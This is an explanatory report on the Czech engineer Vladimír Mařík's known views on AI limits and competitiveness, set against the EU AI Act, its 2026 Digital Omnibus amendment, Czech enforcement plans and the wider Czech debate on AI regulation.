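# Vladimír Mařík on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

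## Who Mařík is and what the AI Act requires

Vladimír Mařík (born 1952) is a Czech professor of control engineering and a founder of the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), a research institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague. He has spent most of his career working on artificial intelligence for industry, both in companies and at the university, and he comments publicly on how the European Union regulates AI. The main EU law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it substantially for the first time and postponed some of its heaviest duties.

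### A career between university and industry

Mařík graduated in control engineering in 1975 and became full professor of technical cybernetics in 1990, according to his old department's page at the Czech Technical University. He specialises in multi-agent systems. In a multi-agent factory, each machine or order has its own small program, called an agent, and the agents set the schedule by exchanging messages. A conventional factory uses one central program to control every machine. If a machine breaks down in a multi-agent factory, the remaining agents can share out its work without anyone rewriting a central plan.

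Mařík did much of this work in industry. According to the conference biography *Vladimir Marik*, he directed the research centre of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory control equipment, from 1992 to 2009. The biography also lists him as founder of the university's Department of Cybernetics, with the dates 1999 to 2013, so he held a corporate and an academic post at once for about a decade. In 2011 he co-wrote a compendium of Rockwell's multi-agent control systems.

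His other long-standing business tie is CertiCon, a Czech software and engineering company. CertiCon's *prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c*, an undated company biography, names him as a co-founder in 1996 and as chairman of the board and executive director since 2010. CertiCon's website now describes it as part of another firm, HTEC. It is unclear whether Mařík kept his posts after that change.

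CIIRC dates from 2013. In *Interview with the Scientific Director prof. Vladimír Mařík*, which CIIRC CTU published for its tenth anniversary, Mařík said the institute's aim was to combine good research with results that industry can use. He said it had three hundred researchers and doctoral students by 2021. The Czech concept of Industry 4.0, an originally German term for networked and largely automated production, took shape between 2014 and 2016, while the institute's new building was under construction. Mařík said the Czech version was broader than the German one because it also covered transport, healthcare and social effects, and he credited CIIRC with a substantial part in that. He also thanked several governments for their support and singled out the politician Karel Havlíček. Havlíček is now minister of industry and trade, and his ministry wrote the Czech law on the AI Act.

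Mařík was CIIRC's first director. The Czech Technical University's *prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c*, an undated directory entry, lists him as CIIRC's scientific director, though some press reports still call him its director. The entry also lists him as head of the Department of Intelligent Systems, chairman of the institute's science council and director of RICAIP, a centre for research on advanced industrial production.

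He has also sat on state bodies. The conference biography calls him vice-chair of the Research, Development and Innovation Council, which advises the government on research policy. The biography is undated but must be from 2019 or later, since it mentions his election that year as a fellow of the engineers' association IEEE. His newest seat is on the Government Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the Czech government set up on 9 November 2026. In Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026), prime minister Andrej Babiš credits Mařík with initiating the council. Brejlová's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* lists him among the members, along with the university's rector Michal Pěchouček and several founders of technology companies. The prime minister chairs the council, and its members are unpaid. Its job is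 to coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major government decisions.

### What the Act demands

The Act bans a small number of practices outright. One is subliminal manipulation, as the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) explains in a public leaflet. The 2026 amendment added two more bans, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if the system's purpose is to produce such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

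Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party check under them, as some medical devices do.

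A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, meet quality criteria for the training data, write technical documentation, protect the system against attack and run a quality management system. A provider that concludes its system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk of harm can treat it as not high-risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

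The conformity assessment, the Act's nearest equivalent to certification, takes place before sale. For most of the systems in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, and outside bodies have a role only for biometric systems. For AI inside products, the manufacturer follows the procedure that the product's own safety law already prescribes. Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards organisations, and the law presumes that a firm which follows them complies. Without them, a firm has to work out for itself what, say, adequate data quality means.

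Transparency duties are lighter and apply to far more companies. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with an AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial.

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter in the Act. It defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. This figure is the total for the whole training run, although the Czech legal portal epravo.cz gives it as operations per second. The European Commission alone supervises these models, so a Czech regulator has no authority over the makers of the largest ones.

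Article 99 of the Act sets the fines. A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People usually quote this figure, which applies only to the bans. For breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is instead the lower of the two amounts. A Czech start-up with a turnover of €10 million that neglected its high-risk duties would therefore face a fine of at most €300,000. The 2026 amendment extended this treatment to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", except for fines over banned practices.

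The Act also requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. In a sandbox, a company agrees on a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time, in real conditions if the plan allows it.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. In the preamble, the legislators said that the harmonised standards and the national authorities were late, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and that they did not mean to lower the level of protection. They were admitting that the EU had not made the preparations its own law needed,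 without conceding that the high-risk requirements were wrong. For Annex III systems, those requirements remain largely intact, with a later start.

Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, attributes the postponement in large part to Czech work in Brussels.

| Date | What applies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans | In force |
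| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to name their supervisors | In force; Czechia missed the deadline |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August | In force for three days |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes must operate | A year later than first planned |
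| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, Annex III uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, Annex I products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The postponement does more than move the dates, because systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus did not suspend any rules that already applied, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so the bans and the duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

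Two of the changes directly affect industrial AI, Mařík's field. The first concerns machinery. Under the original Act, a machine with an AI safety component would have come under both the EU's machinery regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus leaves it almost entirely to the machinery regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers will still face similar requirements, but in one regulation instead of two.

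The second change narrows the term "safety component". AI that only optimises performance, automates a task or checks quality no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that assigns each order to a machine would most likely not count, but software that stops a robot arm when a worker steps too close would count.

Another, smaller relief lets small and mid-sized firms submit simplified technical documentation. Employers must still support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that particular duties under the Act can be lifted.

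### How Czechia applies the Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without the need for a national law. It leaves each state to set up its own enforcement system, and the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the Czech adaptation law as necessary for institutions and sanctions. The Ministry of Industry and Trade presented its draft of that law in autumn 2025. According to epravo.cz, the draft assumes that the Act applies directly and leaves most of the substantive duties to it. The ministry therefore largely avoided gold-plating, which means adding national requirements beyond those in EU law.

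The ministry announced on its social media account (Průmysl a obchod ČR, 2026) that, under the bill, an authority will be able to ask a firm to correct a breach first and will not open offence proceedings if the firm does so. ČTÚ has also promised in its leaflet to be as helpful as possible.

ČTÚ is to be the main supervisor and the single contact point for Brussels. The Czech National Bank will cover the financial firms it already supervises, and the Office for Personal Data Protection will also have a share of the supervision. According to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026), the state standards and metrology office will vet the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and the Czech Standardisation Agency will run the sandbox. The ministry estimates the cost at more than 207 million crowns for 2026 to 2028, with at least 24 posts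 at ČTÚ. Fines for public bodies are capped at 10 million crowns.

The data protection office disputes its role and expects to receive too little money for it, while the national cybersecurity office wants to give opinions only on matters under its own legislation. The same article, from the specialised press, wrongly states that the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. The Omnibus had prevented this a week earlier.

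The adaptation bill has moved slowly. Petr Fiala's government ordered it in May 2025, only three months before the EU's deadline for naming supervisors, and Babiš's government inherited it. The cabinet approved it on 9 November 2026, the same day it created the AI council, and the bill then had to go to the Chamber of Deputies. In *AI laws and regulation in Czech Republic*, the law firm CMS expected adoption in 2026, which now looks optimistic, as there is no public sign of a parliamentary vote as of early December. The ministry has warned that the Commission could open infringement proceedings over the delay, so it wants the law to take effect on the fifteenth day after promulgation.

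ČTÚ already has an AI supervision department, which started work on 1 September 2026, Sedlák reports in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz*. Its head, Anna Hroudová, previously handled the digital economy at the Confederation of Industry, the main employers' association. For now the department can prepare and advise. In *2 August 2026 as a key date for the transparency rules* (2026), ČTÚ recommended that firms establish their role under the Act, identify the duties that go with it and then set up procedures to meet them.

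Those duties apply even without the Czech law, as the attorney Dohnal (2026) reminded companies in August in *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic*. A Czech firm that passes its chatbot off as a human is already breaking the law, although the Czech rules for penalising it are still missing. The sandbox, which might help smaller firms most, was also still being prepared when Průmysl a obchod ČR reported on a meeting of the ministry's AI committee on 1 December 2026.

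## What Mařík has said about AI rules and competitiveness

Mařík has commented on AI in the Czech media for years, but none of his known statements is about the AI Act. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, he objects to in European regulation, or whether he thinks it harms firms or research. In a 2018 interview, before the Act was proposed, he called for limits on AI. His later remarks on competitiveness concern research funding, talent and the weak link between Czech research and Czech industry.

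### The missing statement on the AI Act

The most likely place to find a statement by Mařík on the Act is a three-part interview he gave to the Czech outlet Radio Universum. In the first part, the editor Martina Kociánová asked him about "AI regulation and certification", the ethical and legal issues of AI, and its social and political effects, according to CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík's big interview for Radio Universum*. That announcement doesn't include his answers, and CIIRC CTU published no list of topics for the second and third parts.

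The announcement is undated, but it appeared next to an item about flying taxis at the Paris Olympics, so the interview most likely dates from summer 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. The text of the law was final by then, but companies did not yet have to comply with any of it, and the Digital Omnibus was two years away. Any comments Mařík made on the Act would therefore refer to its original version and deadlines.

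The inclusion of certification among the topics also doesn't establish that Mařík supports it, because the list shows only what Kociánová asked about, not what he proposed. Certification can mean the Act's conformity assessment (which is mostly self-assessment), a compulsory test by an outside body, or a voluntary quality mark that a firm buys to reassure its customers. A person can favour one of these and oppose another.

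The engineering magazine MM Průmyslové spektrum interviewed Mařík for its September 2025 issue, which it devoted to the Brno engineering fair. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in MM Průmyslové spektrum* lists the topics as the future of the Czech economy, how society can adapt to AI, why sharing knowledge matters for success, and his experience at CIIRC and the Equilibrium Institute. Regulation is not among the topics it lists.

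The other is a book, *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?* ("Why not fear artificial intelligence?"), which Mařík wrote with Michal Trčka, David Černý and others. It launched on 11 November 2024, according to CIIRC CTU's *Why not to worry about artificial intelligence?*, a little over three months after the Act entered into force. Linda Kolaříková wrote the chapter on law and ethics. Mařík's chapters cover the history of AI, industrial production and consciousness, and he co-wrote the preface with Trčka and Černý. An opinion on the Act in the book is therefore not necessarily his.

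Mařík's ties to Babiš and Havlíček do not establish his position on the AI Act. He thanked Havlíček for supporting CIIRC, and a seat on the government's AI council does not commit a member to the government's position on a European regulation.

No known statement by Mařík shows that he "opposes overregulation", and the phrase would be too vague to describe his position anyway, because critics of the Act object to different things. Someone who thinks the problem was the missing technical standards may be content now that the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties. Someone who thinks the Act classifies too many harmless systems as high-risk would want the categories themselves changed. A third critic might worry only about the cost of paperwork for small firms.

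### The limits he called for in 2018

Mařík's fullest known statement on limits to AI is an August 2018 interview with the Czech weekly Reflex, titled *Zničí nás roboti?* ("Will robots destroy us?") (Bendová, 2018). The interview does not discuss EU rules, and it appeared before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

Mařík distinguished two things that people call artificial intelligence. He used "real" AI to mean systems and algorithms that are supposed to work and react much as a person would. His examples were software that controls factory robots, steers a self-driving car or finds cancer cells in an image. The example he admired most was production planning, where there is no robot to see but the program saves a great deal of human work. He called the other kind "mystical" or "divine", the notion that something in the universe will gradually instil abilities in machines.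 He compared this to *The Matrix* and dismissed it as science fiction.

He was much less relaxed about weapons. When Bendová asked about killer robots, he said he was of course afraid. He said every general dreams of an autonomous system that can pick out the enemy on a battlefield and destroy him, and that it doesn't matter much whether the machine comes back, because the army can make another. He feared that such machines would carry powerful weapons without being fully under human control. He said people should stop and decide how much autonomy they will allow machines.

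He did not say who should decide, or whether the limit should be a treaty, a national law or something else. When Bendová asked whether humanity is able to stop, he said he asks himself the same question. He said some individuals will always carry on because they see a business opportunity, but the danger is so great that it will force humanity to stop. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a danger can force people to stop only if they recognise it in time and can restrain those who, as he concedes, will always want to continue.

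Mařík thought it reasonable for doctors to use technology to restore a patient's abilities to roughly those of a healthy person. He described research on brain implants that could let paralysed people walk again as excellent, but called going further "playing with fire". He feared that some scientists would go beyond medical use, and said that at some point they must run into an ethical wall.

A limit of this kind depends on the implant's purpose, so a regulator could apply it more easily than a general limit on autonomy. Some cases would still be hard to classify. An implant that restores an eighty-year-old's memory to what it was at forty gives back a lost ability, but the patient may be healthy for their age. Mařík also doubted that enhancement would work well. He expected a chip that made someone a genius at crosswords to weaken their other abilities, though he cited no evidence.

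Bendová asked whether a rich person could use robots and chips to dominate everyone else, and Mařík replied that this was not so far-fetched. He said people already used algorithms on the internet to gain money or influence at the expense of others, through methods ranging from legitimate software to fake news on Facebook and ransomware. He thought people could lose their free society because of AI and that the process had already begun. He said each person must decide whether to let themselves be controlled, and he did not ask for limits. He did not use Facebook himself because he felt it pushed its users in a certain direction.

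Mařík made one remark in the interview about how a rule changes what firms do, and it concerned wages. He said Czech companies were installing robots on a fairly large scale because trade unions were pressing for a higher minimum wage. When labour becomes more expensive, machines become a better buy. He did not present this as harmful, pointing out that there were no queues of unemployed workers. He expected people to retrain for services, healthcare, education or culture, or to share the remaining work and have more free time. The remark does not apply to the AI Act, which makes certain uses of AI more expensive but does not change the price of labour.

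Mařík also told Bendová that neither of them would live to see AI match human intelligence, and that they should be glad. One reason for his prediction was that he expected chip features to shrink to the size of atoms within ten to fifteen years, after which processors could not keep getting smaller or faster as they had before. The other was that machines consist of non-living matter, while consciousness seemed to him to depend on living matter, which changes and reproduces. He thought an artificial brain could not realistically replace a human one in every respect for many centuries.

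Neither reason fully supports his conclusion. Despite the limit on the size of a single processor, developers can use many more processors at once or find better algorithms. The argument about living matter, even if it is right, is about whether a machine can be conscious, and a machine might do a person's work without being conscious. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

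This affects his case for limits as well as his forecast. In 2018 he called for a boundary and added, as good news, that nobody knew how to build a superintelligent machine and that research was not even heading that way. The second claim is no longer true, since the leading AI companies openly pursue such systems. His worry about weapons never depended on it, because a machine that finds and kills an enemy does not need human-level intelligence.

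The AI Act would only partly meet Mařík's 2018 wishes. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and step in, which comes close to a limit on autonomy. But it does not cover systems used only for military purposes, including the autonomous weapons that worried him most. It treats AI in medical implants as a product safety matter and has no general rule against enhancing healthy people. Production planning, his favourite example, mostly falls outside the high-risk duties, unless the software also assigns tasks to individual workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The views Mařík expressed in Reflex are compatible with either supporting or opposing the Act.

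It is impossible to tell whether he has changed his mind about rules since 2018, because there is no later statement of similar detail. The title of the 2024 book does not necessarily mean he has retreated from his earlier fears. In Reflex he was already telling readers not to believe alarming reports about jobs and rejecting the idea of machines with feelings. His strongest fears were about people who would give machines weapons or put chips into healthy brains, and he could still hold those fears while advising the public not to be afraid of AI in general.

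### What he thinks holds Czechia back

Mařík has said much more about why Czechia does not get more out of its AI research. He told Bendová that the country was doing well in the field and in some cases came close to the best in the world. He cited one CIIRC team that had won a world championship for driverless model racing cars and another that had come second among 110 universities in Amazon's chatbot competition. France had also chosen CIIRC as one of eight academic partners for President Macron's AI initiative.

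Mařík thought the Czech state supported mediocrity, which he called "greyness". He said the state funded universities per student instead of for excellence, and schools turned out masses of identical graduates, "an army of soldiers without a commanding elite". In his view, talented young scientists left because the narrow-minded majority held them back. He warned that without them, the country would increasingly become an assembly plant serving nations with visionaries of their own. He thought many politicians understood this but had failed to overcome a national dislike of change and of people who stand out.

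In this account, a country loses competitiveness for entirely domestic reasons. Czech governments control the funding formula and the schools, and Mařík attributed the resistance to change to the national character. It is questionable how much the funding formula explains why talented people leave, since they also go abroad for higher pay or a larger field, and Mařík gave no figures on departures.

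In one later interview, around December 2024, he argued for much more investment in research on AI, robotics and other new technologies, and said the country did not make enough use of its own know-how, according to CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in Academix revue*. The interviewer was Trčka, his co-author on the book.

On 27 March 2025 he took part in a panel at a conference of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence with an army officer, a representative of the electrical engineering industry and two founders of AI companies. According to the moderator's account, *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, Mařík stressed the importance of supporting science. This was topical because the AI researcher Tomáš Mikolov, who had contributed a chapter to Mařík's book, left the Czech Technical University on the day of the panel. The panel then discussed how the country could keep its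 best researchers, and how it could be strong in AI if they go abroad or work for foreign firms at home. The moderator does not attribute those points to any one speaker.

In the same account, the moderator writes that everyone would like balanced rules that protect society without obstructing innovation, but that such rules are very hard to design and need informed, capable people who are not thinking only of their own advantage. This is her own view, though it could be mistaken for Mařík's. The discussion did touch on the relationship between innovation and regulation, but she does not report whether Mařík said anything about it.

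Mařík made his most specific complaint about Czech industry in a Czech Radio interview, *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové, Český Rozhlas* (Čabáková, undated but probably 2025). CIIRC draws only 5% of the university's budget, because large industrial corporations commission much of its research. Mařík was proud that the institute could support itself with little institutional money from the state, and pleased that corporations that could buy research anywhere in the world were buying it in Prague. But the share of money from Czech sources was "very small", and he admitted that CIIRC was not serving Czech industry as much as it had originally hoped.

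In 2018 he described a different problem, a shortage of support for talented people. Here the talent is in place and foreign customers pay for it, but domestic demand is weak. A better funding formula for universities would do little about that. In CIIRC's summary of the interview, he does not explain to Čabáková why Czech firms buy so little. They may be too small to pay for large projects, or they may be subsidiaries that leave research to a parent company abroad. Regulation could in principle also play a part, but the summary does not mention it.

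In October 2025 he welcomed the Czech AI Factory, a project meant to narrow this gap. A Czech consortium led by VŠB – Technical University of Ostrava had won a European contract worth more than a billion crowns to build it. The factory combines a supercomputer with services that connect research with industry and support smaller firms and public bodies. Mařík told Czech Television that "a huge tool" now existed for transferring the results of AI research to industry and society, according to CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík speaks on Události ČT about Czech AI Factory*. His own institute, CIIRC, has a significant part in the project and benefits from it.

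It is also the only known case in which he comments on a specific European AI measure, and he approves of it. The measure funds infrastructure, so his approval does not show what he thinks of European rules. The supercomputer alone will not give Czech firms a reason to commission research. A small manufacturer needs usable data and an employee who can say what problem the AI should solve. The panel in March agreed that firms must prepare in this way before AI can work properly for them.

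## How his views compare with others in the Czech debate

Mařík attributes Czechia's weak use of AI to poor research funding, departing talent and a lack of demand from Czech firms. Others in the Czech debate put more of the blame on EU rules, with some objecting to the text of the AI Act and others to how the EU has carried it out. People also disagree over how much to regulate before anything has gone wrong. Mařík's known statements make his view of the causes fairly clear and his view of advance regulation partly clear. He has no known position on the text of the Act.

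### Regulation, capital and talent

Ondřej Kovařík (2026), in *Pravidla digitální ekonomiky* ("Rules of the digital economy"), argues in detail that regulation makes European firms less competitive. He counts about a hundred EU legislative proposals on digital services since 2010, most of them from 2019 to 2024. His best argument is that costs multiply because a company rarely has to deal with one law at a time. It may face data protection, cybersecurity and data-sharing rules together, and now the AI Act as well. Small firms often suffer more than large ones, even when a law spares them some duties, because they lack the staff and expertise to work out which duties still apply.

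His main Czech figure, a Czech Chamber of Commerce estimate that administrative burdens cost firms up to 72 billion crowns a year, is much weaker evidence. It covers every industry and both EU and national rules, with no separate amount for AI, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Kovařík also concludes, following Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, that the costs of regulation currently exceed its benefits, although he concedes that the costs are very hard to add up. He doesn't want to repeal the rules, because that would also remove their benefits. In May 2024, when he was a member of the European Parliament, he was more positive about the new rules on crypto-assets and AI. The epravo.cz interview *Rozhovor s Ondřejem Kovaříkem* (2024) presented them as a way to create a safe business environment.

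Raluca Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses the same Draghi report to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that Europe's fragmented market, its shortage of investors willing to take risks and its dependence on foreign cloud companies matter far more than its rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2%. But she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors before a company even exists, an effect that would not show up in a survey of compliance spending.

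The investment gap she cites is large. In 2023, AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so complying with it cannot have caused this gap. But investors may have anticipated the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, and EU data protection rules already applied. A shortage of large European funds would produce such a gap, and so would investors' dislike of European rules, so the figures fit both explanations. They also leave out what big technology companies spend on AI from their own profits, so they probably understate the American lead.

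The amounts needed to catch up are larger still. A fourteen-member board that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager published a European AI strategy in September 2026. The board estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, as Nič (2026) reports in *Evropa a špičková AI*. The Commission is offering €10 billion of public money for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to E15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory*. Lighter rules might bring in some of the missing private money, but firms' savings on paperwork would not come close to €800 billion.

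Comparing Czechia with other EU countries is more useful than comparing it with America, because the AI Act binds all member states equally. Martin Jiránek, the industry ministry's commissioner for startups, presented the figures at a seminar in the Chamber of Deputies (CTU 2026, republished from Lupa.cz). Over the past decade Czechia produced 89 startups per million inhabitants, while the European average was 208 and Estonia had close to 700. Of the Czech startups that reach a value of $50 million, 43% move abroad. EU rules cannot explain why Czechia does so much worse than Estonia, but national law may explain part of the difference. In 2023 Poland met about 34% of the standards in a European ranking of startup conditions. Within two years, after a series of legal changes, it met 80% and rose into the top three. Czechia also improved, from 30% to 60%, but still ranks around 20th because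 other countries improved too.

Most speakers at that seminar thought EU rules were unhelpful but not the biggest problem. Patrik Tovaryš of Meta, which has an obvious interest in lighter rules, said the company had no plans to launch its newest smart glasses in the EU because unclear rules made the launch too risky. Part of his complaint was about a requirement for replaceable batteries, which is unrelated to the AI Act. Marek Miltner, co-founder of the startup PangeAI, called "overregulated Europe" a myth and largely American propaganda, arguing that California regulates just as harshly. His example was California's ban on selling combustion cars from 2035, which is weak evidence about software regulation. He argued more convincingly that a standard contract lets a founder and an investor in Silicon Valley agree in hours, while Europeans can spend months with lawyers and notaries. Petr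 Štěpánek of the health startup Macromo said local investors often demand 40 to 50% of a company in the first round, which leaves too little to offer later investors.

Mařík is closer to Csernatoni than to Kovařík here, since his complaints are about funding, talent and demand. But he has not ranked those problems against regulation in any known statement, so his complaints don't show that he thinks regulation matters less. Michal Pěchouček, the rector of his university, seems to have made that comparison. Goldbergerová (2026), who interviewed Pěchouček for the magazine Hrot, writes that excessive regulation is often mentioned but is not the main reason Europe trails the United States and China.

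E15's *Česko má potenciál v AI, kyberbezpečnosti i obraně* lists EU regulation alongside scarce capital and the difficult transfer of research into practice as obstacles raised in a November 2026 debate between the MEP Ondřej Krutílek and Pavel Jovanovič, head of the Central Bohemian Innovation Centre. Krutílek wants Czechia to build on its industrial tradition and to see AI mainly as a tool for industry, with chatbots as only a part of it. Mařík has spent his career on industrial AI.

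### The Act's text and its execution

The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic has focused on how the Act is implemented. It joined 20 other European business associations and startups in a statement to the Commission that appears to date from June 2025. According to the Confederation's *European Industry Calls for More Practical AI Standards*, the signatories feared that the Act's technical standards were becoming too prescriptive and fragmented, in ways that hurt small firms. They asked the EU to include the Act in its simplification programme and to delay some provisions until the standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models were ready. They also wanted requirements that set a level of performance and let firms choose how to meet it, and closer alignment with international standards.

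The Digital Omnibus has since met the first request and much of the second. Jan Kavalírek, who proposed the postponement as the Czech government's AI commissioner, defended it on the same grounds. Sedlák quotes him as saying that firms would otherwise have risked penalties for missing requirements before the infrastructure for meeting them existed. Kavalírek now works as an "AI ambassador" under the Confederation and other organisations, so he is not a neutral source.

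Radim Polčák, a legal scholar and vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, also objects to the timing. According to the summary of his E15 interview, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* (July 2026), the Act took effect too early, and the EU was amending it before it had fully applied. He expects the big technology companies to adapt to the new European rules, though with plenty of exceptions. He sees a clear advantage in having a European regulation. If this were only Czech law, he said, nobody would bother talking to the Czechs. That is a good argument against leaving AI to national parliaments, because a country of under eleven million people has little influence over a foreign company that can withdraw a product.

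The most detailed evidence on this dispute is German and European, not Czech. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) carried out 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation. They chose companies of different sizes, in sectors from banking to manufacturing, along with civil society organisations. They coded the interview transcripts for recurring themes and grouped these into broader categories. This method can find problems that a questionnaire would miss, but it cannot show how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and helped find participants.

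Most interviewees liked the Act's aims. A representative of the software company SAP said one European law was easier to follow than 27 national ones. Many complaints were about execution, such as late guidance, missing authorities and having nobody to ask. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, said her firm did not know what it should already be doing and what it could put off. Jürgen Bering of the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, however, thought businesses had helped cause the delays and found it hypocritical that they then used them as a reason to reopen the law.

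But interviewees also found faults in the text of the Act. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and existing German rules on bank risk management at about 90%. A small firm that wants to test its system for discrimination may need data on ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance said it was unclear how to comply with both laws. Interviewees also complained that medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, the conformity mark it needs to be sold in the EU, while under the AI Act the mark seems to come first.

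A postponement would not resolve conflicts of this kind, and firms would face them in 2028 instead of 2027. Hacker and colleagues therefore recommended removing duplicate procedures and leaving more of the oversight of high-risk systems to sectoral law, as well as adjusting the deadlines. The Omnibus later did something similar for machinery, so legislators evidently accepted that part of the problem was in the Act's text.

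Businesses ask for conflicting things from AI law. Kovařík wants laws that set principles instead of detailed technical rules, because detail goes out of date quickly. He objects that the EU often regulates AI models as if they were engineering products. Several companies in the German study complained instead that the Act was too vague for them to know how to comply. A law made of principles would suit a large firm that can pay lawyers to interpret them, but a small manufacturer may be better off with a detailed standard it can follow. Regulatory sandboxes, which Kovařík also favours, could help because a firm could ask the authority about its own product, but they can take only a limited number of firms.

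### How much to regulate in advance

President Petr Pavel told the Globsec conference in Prague that AI regulation is partly necessary but must not be excessive, according to Brno Daily's *Globsec*. Almost everyone in the Czech debate could agree with that, so it offers little guidance on what to regulate.

In *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* ("We are waiting for an AI Chernobyl, but we don't have to"), former European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová (2026) argues for acting before a disaster. She says caution about AI is no longer peculiar to Europe. She cites an unusually urgent joint appeal by the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and the Trump administration's decision to block foreign states from using Anthropic's model Fable. She warns that such technology can strengthen cyber defence but also make attacks faster, larger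 and more sophisticated.

This is a strong argument for controls on the most powerful models, because a serious cyberattack can do its damage before a regulator can react, but a much weaker one for the Act's duties on products such as software that ranks job applicants. Jourová's emphasis has also changed. According to European Interest, she told a Prague conference as a European commissioner that AI should develop without too much regulation as long as privacy was respected.

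Rosa, of the Prague AI company GoodAI, takes the opposite view. While the Act was still under negotiation, he said the healthiest solution would be to regulate after a problem has occurred. He accepted that critics would say lives were at risk, but replied that "not innovating may cost us more lives", according to GoodAI. His argument is strong in medicine, where a delayed cancer test can kill people just as a faulty one can. It is weaker where the harm is hard to trace. A rejected job applicant will usually never learn that a biased program was responsible, so regulators may never hear of the problem.

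Tomáš Mikolov, a language-model researcher then at CIIRC, objected mainly to the people writing the rules. In an interview for The Recursive's *CEE Journey to AI Excellence*, part of a 2023 report on the region, he said some of the plans he had seen "were clearly prepared by non-experts" who had not consulted the AI community. He feared that American and Chinese companies would dominate the industry, making European talk about ethics futile. He wanted rules that protected both industry and citizens, but admitted that he did not follow the regulation closely.

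The AI entrepreneur Jan Tyl pointed out that weakness in January 2024, complaining in a post on alphai.cz that about five interviews with Mikolov had given him no specific criticism of the Act. Tyl was advertising his own AI assistant for EU rules at the time, but the complaint seems fair, at least for the 2023 interview. Even if non-experts wrote a rule, critics still have to identify what is wrong with it. Mikolov's suspicion has some support in the German study, in which SAP said the Commission often ignored how companies and customers actually deal with each other.

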